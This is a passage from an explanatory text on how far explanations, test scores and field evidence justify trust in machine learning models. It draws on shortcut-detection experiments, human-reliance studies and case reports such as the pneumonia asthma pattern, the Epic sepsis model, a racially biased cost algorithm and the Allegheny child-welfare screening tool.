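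Planting a shortcut does not guarantee that a network will use it, so the researchers measured this directly. Their spurious score for a shortcut and its class is a conditional probability:

spurious score = P(model predicts the class once the shortcut is added | model did not predict the class before)

If researchers paste the tag onto 1,000 untagged X-rays that the model does not label "pre-puberty", and the model then labels 900 of them "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on a shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every shortcut and every class. Researchers can compute the score without an explanation, by running the model on altered images, but only for shortcuts they have thought of.

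They then tested four feature attribution methods by comparing saliency maps. Their index of visual similarity is close to 0 for unrelated images. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Measure | What it compares | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | The faulty model's map of a tagged image, and an ideal map that highlights only the tag | High |
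| Cause for concern | The faulty and normal models' maps of an untagged image | Low |
| False alarm | The faulty and normal models' maps of a tagged image | Low |

These were the average scores on the hand X-rays for two of the methods. The other two methods scored much like the gradient method.

| | Gradient, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided BackProp, tag | Guided BackProp, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
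| Known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

An engineer who suspects that a model relies on the tag will usually see it highlighted in maps of tagged images. The blur hardly shows up, even for someone looking for it. The maps may also highlight the tag when the model ignores it. For tagged hand X-rays, normal models' maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map that highlights only the tag. Guided BackProp was best at highlighting a tag that the model used, but also the most likely to raise a false alarm. This fits its failure in the earlier randomisation test, where its maps hardly changed when the network's weights did.

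The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. The gradient method scored 0.37, which means that the faulty and normal models' maps of ordinary X-rays were only weakly alike. The engineer could not use this difference as a warning, because they have only one model and nothing to compare it with, and a map of an untagged X-ray cannot highlight a tag. Two normal networks that started from different random weights might also produce rather different maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods could reliably reveal an unknown shortcut.

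They also tested two other kinds of explanation. In a concept test, someone supplies examples of a concept, such as X-rays with tags, and the method estimates how strongly the model's predictions of a class depend on that concept. The test detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms than the maps. But if the engineer tested only the bones that a radiologist would examine, the results did not distinguish a faulty model from a normal one. The second method ranks training images by their influence on an output. It ranked more tagged images near the top for a faulty model than for a normal one, but only if the engineer asked about an image that contained the tag.

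The researchers tried to automate the search for concepts by cutting images into pieces and testing each kind of piece. The software picked out the tag as a separate piece in only a quarter of the examples, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

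| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who knew about possible shortcuts and had concept tests leaned towards rejecting the faulty model. The researchers conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who did not know what to look for.

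Among people who had not been told about shortcuts, every type of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference from having no explanation. With saliency maps or concept tests, the normal model's median stayed at 4, so these people could tell the two models apart slightly. With influential training images, both models got a 3, which suggests general caution. A 3 is neither a recommendation nor a refusal, so a hospital that relied on these people to stop a faulty model would probably have ended up using it.

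This study does not really contradict the husky experiment, in which students saw photographs that contained the shortcut, could recognise it at once, and knew that snow does not make an animal a wolf. Explanations are much less useful when any of these conditions is missing. In lending, the condition most likely to be missing is the knowledge that a feature is irrelevant, because almost everything in an applicant's file could plausibly be related to repayment.

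### Maps that highlight whatever stands out

The false alarms raise doubt about earlier successes. In a well-known 2019 case, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied an attribution method to a classifier of horses and cars, and the resulting map highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class, so people took the map as proof that the method could expose a shortcut. But a watermark also has sharp edges and is brighter than its surroundings, so the map might have highlighted it even if the model had learned nothing from it.

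Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They made three versions of the training data. In one, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so a model could use the watermark as a shortcut for telling them apart. In another, half of each class had the watermark, so it gave no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. The researchers scored the models by how often they ranked a random photograph from one class above a random photograph from the other, where 50% is chance. Models that had learned the shortcut scored 92% on similar data, but 79% when cats and dogs had the watermark equally often.

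The researchers then applied five attribution methods to test images with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, its area received roughly twice as much importance as an average part of the image. This was true of models that had learned the shortcut, models trained with an uninformative watermark, and models trained without one. Depending on the method, whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge detector that uses no model gave similar results.

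The researchers also reversed the scale used to store the images, so that bright pixels had low numbers and dark pixels had high ones. The retrained models were about as accurate as before, but two of the five methods now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. The pictures themselves had not changed, so those methods were responding largely to the size of the numbers.

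Clark and colleagues say that other researchers should re-examine past successes in case the shortcut was just the most conspicuous thing in the picture. The husky result raises the same concern, since snow is conspicuous too. However, that result may still hold, because the five methods they tested did not include LIME, which works by hiding parts of the image and recording how the output changes.

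A map that highlights a watermark can be correct. Models that had never seen the watermark scored 90% on clean images but 87% when half the images had it, so it affected their outputs. A model for which the watermark was uninformative may also sensibly use that part of the image to correct for it. In either case, an engineer who concluded from the map that the model had learned to associate watermarks with dogs would be wrong, and might spoil a good model by trying to repair it. The experiments used one common type of network and each method's default settings, so other combinations may do better.

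### Predicting new behaviour from familiar data

In all these experiments, somebody looks at an explanation and tries to think of why the model might fail. In a more ambitious study, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) examined models only on familiar data and used what they saw to predict how the models would treat a kind of data that was new to every model.

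Researchers trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to judge strings of brackets as true or false. A model could learn either of two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. The string (()()) passes both rules, ((( fails both, and )( passes only the counting rule. The training data contained only strings that passed both rules or failed both, so a model could classify them all correctly with either rule.

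All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. The researchers then gave them 1,000 strings that passed the counting rule but failed the nesting rule. Sixty-six models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18 judged the strings by the first bracket alone, although they had not followed that rule on the familiar data, where it would have failed. The others fell in between. Some models that differed only in their random starting weights, or only in the order of their training examples, ended up more than 90 percentage points apart on these strings. These networks clearly show the problem of the two loan models, because no held-out test could have separated them.

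A Transformer contains attention heads, components that give a numerical weight to each earlier item in the text. Li and colleagues looked at the weights each head assigned at the end of a string. Some heads gave different weights to positions where more brackets had closed than opened, which breaks the nesting rule, than to all other positions. They guessed that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule on the new strings.

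Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. The method found 68% of the models that rejected most of the strings. The 96% slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because few of the two-layer models preferred counting. A fairer test is to use the heads to tell apart two models, one that follows the nesting rule and one that does not. This worked about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

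Predictions based on how the researchers had trained each model, including its number of layers, were even more accurate, at 95%. But this advantage depended on having already seen models with the same settings. For new combinations of settings, predictions from the training details were right only 54% of the time, compared with 73% for predictions from the heads.

The researchers then disabled the attention patterns by forcing every head to weight all earlier items equally. For one type of head, this made the models worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected if the head helped to apply the rule. For another type, it made the models better at rejecting them, even though the presence of these heads was a sign that a model followed the nesting rule. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics research, where a study can link red hair to tolerance of painkillers without showing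 that either causes the other.

An explanation can therefore predict behaviour without being faithful in the sense of identifying its causes. Conversely, researchers who disable part of a model, see no change on familiar data and conclude that the part does nothing could be badly wrong about new data. Disabling the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often had large effects on the new ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

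The team repeated the work with 79 larger models, though still tiny by current standards, that turned English statements into questions. The training sentences were consistent with moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front. These rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." A head that put a lot of weight on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted which rule a model would follow with about 76% accuracy in the same pairwise test. Disabling these heads made almost no difference.

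This work supports the claim that a large model's internal activity on familiar data can contain information about how it will behave on new data, and that this information can be missing from its test score. It does not supply a method that anyone could use on a leading language model today. Li and colleagues knew the two rules in advance and had hundreds of similar models, along with test strings that showed which rule each one followed. Nobody can list the rules that a large language model might be following, or afford to train hundreds of copies to learn which internal patterns go with which rules. The researchers also expect individual heads to matter less in larger models.

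Anyone who already has the deciding strings can run the model on them, which is more accurate than reading its attention. The method is most useful when the new data do not exist yet, but then nobody can check which patterns go with success. A bank could partly address this by training many small models on loans made before 2008, checking which ones stayed accurate during the crisis, and looking for internal signs that those models shared. If it then looked for the same signs in its current model, it would be assuming that the next recession will resemble the last one.

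### How people rely on a model in new conditions

If neither test scores nor explanations give enough warning, a bank may hope that its officers will notice when the model stops working. They start at a disadvantage, because they have probably seen the model's accuracy on held-out data. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that both the accuracy laypeople are told about and the accuracy they observe can affect their trust. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) points out that feedback about performance on one dataset becomes unreliable when the data change.

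Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested how people use a model on cases unlike those it learned from. Participants used a simple model to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release or reoffend, or to identify people's professions from biographies. In the tasks about defendants, the model had learned only from people over 25 in one dataset and over 26 in the other, and the new cases were younger. In the biography task, it had learned from longer texts, and the new ones were shorter. The model's accuracy dropped by about 10 percentage points on the younger defendants and about 7 on the shorter biographies. The researchers split the data to make these drops as large as possible, so a typical split would have produced smaller ones.

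Each participant saw ten familiar and ten new cases. On familiar cases, people with the model did worse than the model alone in every task. On the new cases with young defendants, they occasionally did slightly better than the model, partly because the model was less accurate there. People also agreed with the model less often about young defendants than about older ones, including when it was wrong. This difference is consistent with warranted trust, but people may just have stronger opinions about young defendants. With the biographies, people agreed with the model more on the new cases than on the familiar ones, even though it was less accurate on the new ones.

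Another experiment found the same pattern. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied reliance when the inputs to a model change. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) reports Chiang and Yin's surprising finding that people relied on the model more on unfamiliar data, where it did worse. Perhaps people find unusual cases harder and want more help with them. That would be reasonable if the model were still as good as before, and it would explain why whether reliance rises or falls depends on the task. Whatever the reason, a bank cannot assume that its officers will become more careful when the model does worse.

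Liu and colleagues also tested interactive explanations. Participants could change a defendant's age or criminal record, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. In the defendant tasks, participants with these tools found the model's help more useful but were no more accurate. They were also more likely to name age and race among the most important features, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model. The researchers suspect that the tools reinforced participants' existing biases. This could happen if people mostly used the tools to test what they already believed.

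### Evidence from the new setting

The most direct reason to trust a model in new conditions is that it has passed a test in those conditions. A bank that opens in a second city can score applicants there and wait to see who defaults, but it needs many borrowers to tell whether the scores are wrong. Suppose it lends to 400 people, each with a predicted default risk of 5%. If the predictions are right, the bank should expect 20 defaults, but chance alone could produce anything from about 12 to 28. A true default rate of 7% would give 28 on average, so the bank could easily miss the problem. With 2,000 borrowers, the range is about 81 to 119, and a true rate of 7% would give around 140, which would stand out.

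The bank also learns nothing about the people it refuses. Liu and colleagues had the same limitation in one of their court datasets, where they could study only defendants released before trial. To find out whether the model is too harsh on some group in the new city, the bank would have to lend to some people it would normally reject.

When no data from the new conditions exist, the bank can at least split its old records by date or place rather than at random. Training on one period and testing on a later one, as researchers did with American mortgages from 2006 and 2010, shows how well the model would have performed after a real change. This is a much harder test than a random split, though a future change may be of a different kind.

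The bank should also state the conditions in which it has tested the model, so that officers know when a case falls outside them. Lai and colleagues show that ordinary people can help to set such limits. They asked 240 crowdworkers to act as moderators of an online community, using a model that flags toxic comments. The workers searched for keywords, looked at how the model handled comments containing them, and listed the keywords for which they thought it was reliable. The model then acted only on comments that contained a listed keyword.

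With these limits, a larger share of the comments the model flagged were really toxic. When the model had learned from the community's own comments, using it with the limits worked better than using it without them or simply banning the listed words. When it had learned from other data, the limits still improved it, but the simple ban did better. So stated limits can reduce the harm from an unsuitable model without making it worth using. The workers also set the limits after seeing how the model handled comments from that community, whereas a bank that has never lent during a recession has no comparable results to examine.

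Another weakness of a range is that the bank can define it only by things it records. The bank might limit the model to salaried applicants with debts below a certain level. Many of the 2010 mortgage applicants would have met limits like these and still been riskier than they looked.

Explanations can help with these gaps if people use them to make predictions and then test those predictions. LIME's finding about the word "Posting" implied that the newsgroup classifier would do badly on pages without message headers, and Ribeiro and colleagues confirmed this by collecting such pages. If an explanation suggests that the loan model depends on postcodes, the bank can apply the spurious score by swapping the postcodes in a few hundred old applications, counting how many decisions change, and comparing the result with what the explanation implied. Before it opens in the second city, the bank can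 also write down which applicants it expects the model to misjudge. If the early defaults there fall mostly among those applicants, the bank has a reason to take the explanation's other warnings seriously before there are enough defaults to test them.

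## Case reports and studies of models in use

Once the bank starts using its loan model, its ordinary business produces evidence that no experiment can. In experiments, researchers who plant a shortcut in a model already know what the fault is, and crowdworkers who follow bad advice lose a few cents. In a hospital or a child-welfare office, nobody intended the model's faults, the records are as messy as usual, and a mistake can kill someone.

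Researchers studying a model in use don't control the other factors that affect the outcome. If defaults fall in the year after a bank installs its model, the model may be better than the old method, or the economy may have improved. Published cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because faults that nobody discovers go unreported. Case reports can show that a kind of failure happens and how people found it, but not how common it is.

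### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma patients

In the mid-1990s, an American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is how often a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, so 0.5 is chance.)

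*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project nevertheless chose logistic regression. The researchers had also trained a less accurate system made of readable rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment greatly reduced their risk. If a hospital had used the prediction to send these patients home, they would have gone without that treatment and been more likely to die.

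A held-out test could not have revealed this, because the held-out asthma patients had gone to intensive care too. The researchers reasoned that the neural network must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns they couldn't see. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive unusually aggressive treatment, and the network might then recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could fix it by changing one weight.

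So the rule system exposed a fault in a different model trained on similar patients. A bank could likewise train a readable model alongside its black box and look for strange patterns in the data. But even if the readable model looked sensible, the black box might still have learned something worse.

Caruana and colleagues later went back to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a more flexible kind of readable model. It adds up a separate score for each feature and for a few pairs of features:

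risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₁₂(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve or coloured grid that a doctor can look at. The model turns the total into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A total of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%, close to the average. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that risk to about 23%. The model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a black-box method that combines many decision trees.

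The asthma pattern appeared again, and the graphs also suggested that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also get earlier or more aggressive care, but they could not confirm this from the model, which shows associations and not their causes. Another graph revealed an oddity in the records, where about 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero and nobody had one between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

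Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on who is using the model. In the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know who will die under the usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know whether that patient would die without it. For the doctor, the model is trained for the wrong objective, and acting on its predictions would also cause a distribution shift.

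The same thing could happen in lending. Suppose a bank has always phoned its self-employed borrowers every month, and they default less often as a result. A model trained on these records will rate self-employment as safe. If the bank then stops the calls because these borrowers look safe, defaults will rise.

### The sepsis model that warned too late

Nobody used the pneumonia network on patients, so the harm it would have done is unknown. The Epic sepsis model, however, was already in hundreds of American hospitals when outsiders tested it. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released the model in 2018. The model scores every patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score is high. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

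Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays. About one in eight of these involved sepsis, so the model caught 843 cases and missed 1,709, or 67%. Flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught about 460. Only 183 of the patients the model caught had not already received timely antibiotics, which is one for every 38 stays flagged.

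In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why the two sets of figures differed. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. The original model also used antibiotics as an input, which helped it "predict" sepsis that clinicians had already noticed.

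Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic had tested the contract that the model would agree with clinicians, while hospitals wanted a contract that it would warn them first. Epic's figures could be correct and still give hospitals no reason to trust the warnings.

The original model was a form of logistic regression, which the pneumonia project chose because people could read it. A doctor who noticed antibiotics among the inputs might have guessed that the warnings would come late, but finding out how late, and for how many patients, required data on what happened to them.

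### What happened to the sepsis model afterwards

Epic released a revised, more complicated model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that doctors from leading organisations had helped choose an international consensus definition of sepsis for the new model.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Each system had adjusted the model to its own patients and was already using it. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

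| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new model outperformed the old one at every site, where the old one's AUCs on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But a score of 30 would trigger an alert at one hospital and not at another, so a hospital could not simply copy another's threshold. The new model did better at hospitals where more of the sepsis began before patients reached a ward. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* also describes differences between hospitals for the original model.

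The last row of the table matters because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. Epic does not consider the model's scores reliable for these patients. If we count them as missed, the model caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan (60% of the 70% included in the study).

Results also depend on what counts as one prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the new model had an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once, but 0.62 when every score counted separately. The second method gave about 24 false alerts for each true one. It is closer to what the nurses who answer the alerts experience, though a hospital manager might reasonably quote the first figure.

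Using a model can also distort the test of it. Under the 2026 study's definition, a patient has sepsis only if a clinician has ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case and the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues were reassured that sepsis rates did not change when the new model arrived. But all four systems had previously used alerts from the old model, which could have had the same effect, so comparing rates before and after the switch would not reveal it. The researchers also did not test whether the model saved lives.

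Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) reported in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* that the old model lacked meaningful sensitivity and that random alerts would have been about as good at identifying patients without sepsis. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model as of August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Hospitals may have reasons for keeping the old model despite its poor record.

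### The algorithm that ranked the sick by their bills

Some American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. Industry estimates suggest that these algorithms cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such algorithm at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling others in the top 45%.

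The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input. Testing its accuracy, even separately for each race, would have revealed little wrong.

The hospital was using the score, a prediction of cost, to find the patients with the greatest need. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, so any accurate prediction of cost will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues mention possible reasons for the difference in cost, such as difficulty in getting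 to appointments and doctors' treatment of Black patients. When they simulated a selection that treated equally sick people equally, the proportion of Black patients in the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Explaining individual scores would probably not have helped. A faithful explanation might have listed a patient's diagnoses, medicines and past costs, which all sound like good reasons for extra care. A doctor who trusted the algorithm after reading that explanation would have had an accurate idea of how it worked but been wrong about its purpose.

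### Evidence that a model has the right goal

Obermeyer and colleagues used a test that anyone can apply to other models, if they have the data. First, choose the outcome that people really care about and measure it separately from the outcome that the model predicts. Then take people from different groups who have the same score and compare their average outcomes. If H is health, R is the score, and A and B are two groups, the model passes when

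average H for group A at score R = average H for group B at score R

at every score. The hospital's algorithm passed this test for cost but failed it for health, which shows that the fault was in the choice of what to predict. More data or a better training method would have made it a better predictor of the wrong thing.

To see how much this choice matters, the researchers trained three models on the same patients in the same way, changing only the outcome each model predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients whom each model rated highest.

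| The model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models was best at finding what it had been trained to find, but their performance differed only modestly. The proportion of Black patients, however, nearly doubled. Someone who compared the models only by accuracy might have thought the hospital's choice hardly mattered.

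The test depends on how well H is measured. Patients get a diagnosis only if they see a doctor, so a count of diagnoses could understate illness among people with poor access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also checked laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Such a comparison can more easily show that a goal is wrong than that it is right. Even with a good measure of H, the sickest patients may not be the ones who would benefit most from the programme. Health systems assume that they are, and testing this assumption would take a different kind of study.

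The bank could run the same test on its loan model. Suppose tenants and homeowners with a score of 0.05 default equally often, but 20% of these tenants and 8% of these homeowners say in a survey that they have skipped meals to make their payments. The model then treats the two groups fairly in predicting default, but it is a poor guide to who can afford a loan. The bank might decide that only default matters, but it would have to defend that decision openly.

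Human review did little to correct the hospital's algorithm. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If doctors had picked at random among people with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference between the two could easily be chance. If they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, it would have been 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues say that doctors redressed a small part of the bias, which seems to overstate the effect of the review.

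The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers and tried predicting a mixture of health and cost instead, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### The call workers who did not follow wrong scores

The hospital's doctors had no obvious sign that a score was misleading, but call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more information to judge by. They answer a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect and decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, using public records about the family. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home is high enough, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's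 approval to skip it.

The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the recorded values. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. Running this as an experiment would have been unethical, because it would have meant deliberately giving false scores to children who might be in danger.

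The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but they changed which reports they investigated. Among reports whose correct score made an investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They also departed from the tool more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all the reports it marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others.

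Their extra concern was usually justified. Among the investigated reports with scores of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest. Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as reports with correct scores.

This resembles Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust, because the fault made some scores worse without changing how they looked, and the workers relied less on those scores. But the workers may not have recognised any particular score as wrong. They had heard the call and could read the family's records, and if they gave some weight to their own judgement, their decisions would follow the correct score more closely than a false one. That is enough to protect some families, but it doesn't lead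 anyone to report the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs.

They also point out that following a score and trusting it are different in this job. A worker may believe that a family is at high risk and still decide against an investigation because there was one last month.

Unlike many users of AI, the county's workers had original records that were still correct when the tool's inputs were wrong, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Clinicians in the trial with biased models had only short case descriptions, and heat maps did little to protect them from the models' bias. If the bank replaces its experienced officers with people who have only ever worked with the model, it should not expect them to do as well as the Allegheny workers.

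### Explanations at work

Since the Allegheny tool gave no explanations, the case can't show whether they would have helped. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have noticed that an explanation left out a family's history, or they might have trusted the explanation and stopped opening the records, in which case they would have missed more children at risk.

Studies that could settle this are rare. Kraft and colleagues cite reviews in which about 20% of evaluations of explainable AI involved users, and about 5% involved real users doing real tasks. Their own 2025 study of sleep scorers is one of the exceptions, with about twelve hours of recordings for each participant. Judged by the clinical labels, scorers with AI help did significantly better than scorers without it, and they disagreed with each other less. The closer agreement may be an improvement in a field where experts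 often disagree, but people who consult the same model will tend to agree even when it is wrong.

The sleep study involved real professionals and real recordings, but it took place outside routine care. I know of no published case in which a workplace gave explanations to some staff but not others and then tracked what happened to patients or customers. Claims that explanations make deployed models safer therefore rest mostly on experiments and on cases like the pneumonia model, which experts inspected before anyone used it.

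### How long a good record lasts

Doctors could find the fault in the pneumonia rules by reading them because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Anyone who asked what the health-cost algorithm's score predicted could have objected to that choice, but health records were needed to show how many people it affected. Reading the Allegheny tool's model would not have revealed the fault, which was in the data that reached it. The county could have found that fault by regularly comparing the tool's inputs with the original records, without waiting to see what happened to any child.

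Outcomes are the best evidence about a model in use, but they can arrive too late. A hospital knows within days whether a patient had sepsis, while the bank waits up to two years to see whether a borrower defaults. The number of alerts is easy to count and available sooner. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid admission, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. A sudden increase in alerts is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model is at fault. The model may have become less accurate with a new kind of patient, or there may have been more very sick people to flag.

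The data in the Michigan validation ended in October 2019, six months before the pause. Even an excellent result from that period would have been a poor guide to the model's performance in April 2020. Models can also get worse without a pandemic. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* mentions an analysis by the news site STAT in which the predictive value of Epic's algorithm dropped significantly over time. Publication adds delay. When the 2026 validation appeared, its newest data were more than 11 months old, and Emory's were 17 months old.

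A record therefore lasts only until the people, the data or the way staff use the model change enough to matter, which can happen in a month. To watch for such changes, the bank could check a sample of live applications against the original documents every week and track its refusal rate. It could also count how many new borrowers miss a payment in their first three months. The bank would have to check on older loans how well these early missed payments predict defaults. But if they doubled among borrowers with the same scores, the bank would have good reason to stop relying on the model long before the first two-year results came in.

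## Documents, audits and outside evaluators as evidence about development

A loan applicant cannot see the checks a bank runs on its model. The bank may be in a similar position if it bought the model from a supplier that keeps the training data secret. Although neither can inspect the model properly, both can ask whether its developers did their work well.

Confidence in development is the belief that they did. For the loan model, it makes four claims:

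- The developers used records that suited the task, and had the right to use them.
- They trained the model in the way they describe.
- They tested it in ways that could have revealed serious faults, and reported the results even when they were bad.
- They had good reasons for releasing it when they did.

These claims are about what people did in the past. The model's later performance can make them more or less plausible but cannot prove or disprove them.

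Lipton uses the similar-sounding term "algorithmic transparency" for what anyone can prove about the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, even on data that nobody has seen yet. Lipton notes that deep neural networks have no such guarantee. The proof for linear models might reassure a bank that retrains its model automatically every month, but it is not evidence of good conduct, because it would hold even if a supplier had invented half the records.

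### Statements and documents

Evidence about development is stronger the harder it is for a careless developer to produce. The developer's own claims are the weakest evidence, because a careless developer can write "rigorously tested" in a brochure just as a careful one can.

Structured documents help by making the claims specific. A datasheet describes a dataset, including who collected it, from whom and for what purpose. A model card describes a model's intended use, its known limits and its accuracy for different groups of people. A system card covers a whole product, including the safeguards around the model, and AI companies often publish one with a new language model. From an honest datasheet for the loan model's data, a bank in another city would learn that all the borrowers lived in one place, a risk that the held-out test can't reveal. Specific claims are also easier to prove false,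 but the developer still chooses what to write, and readers usually can't check it.

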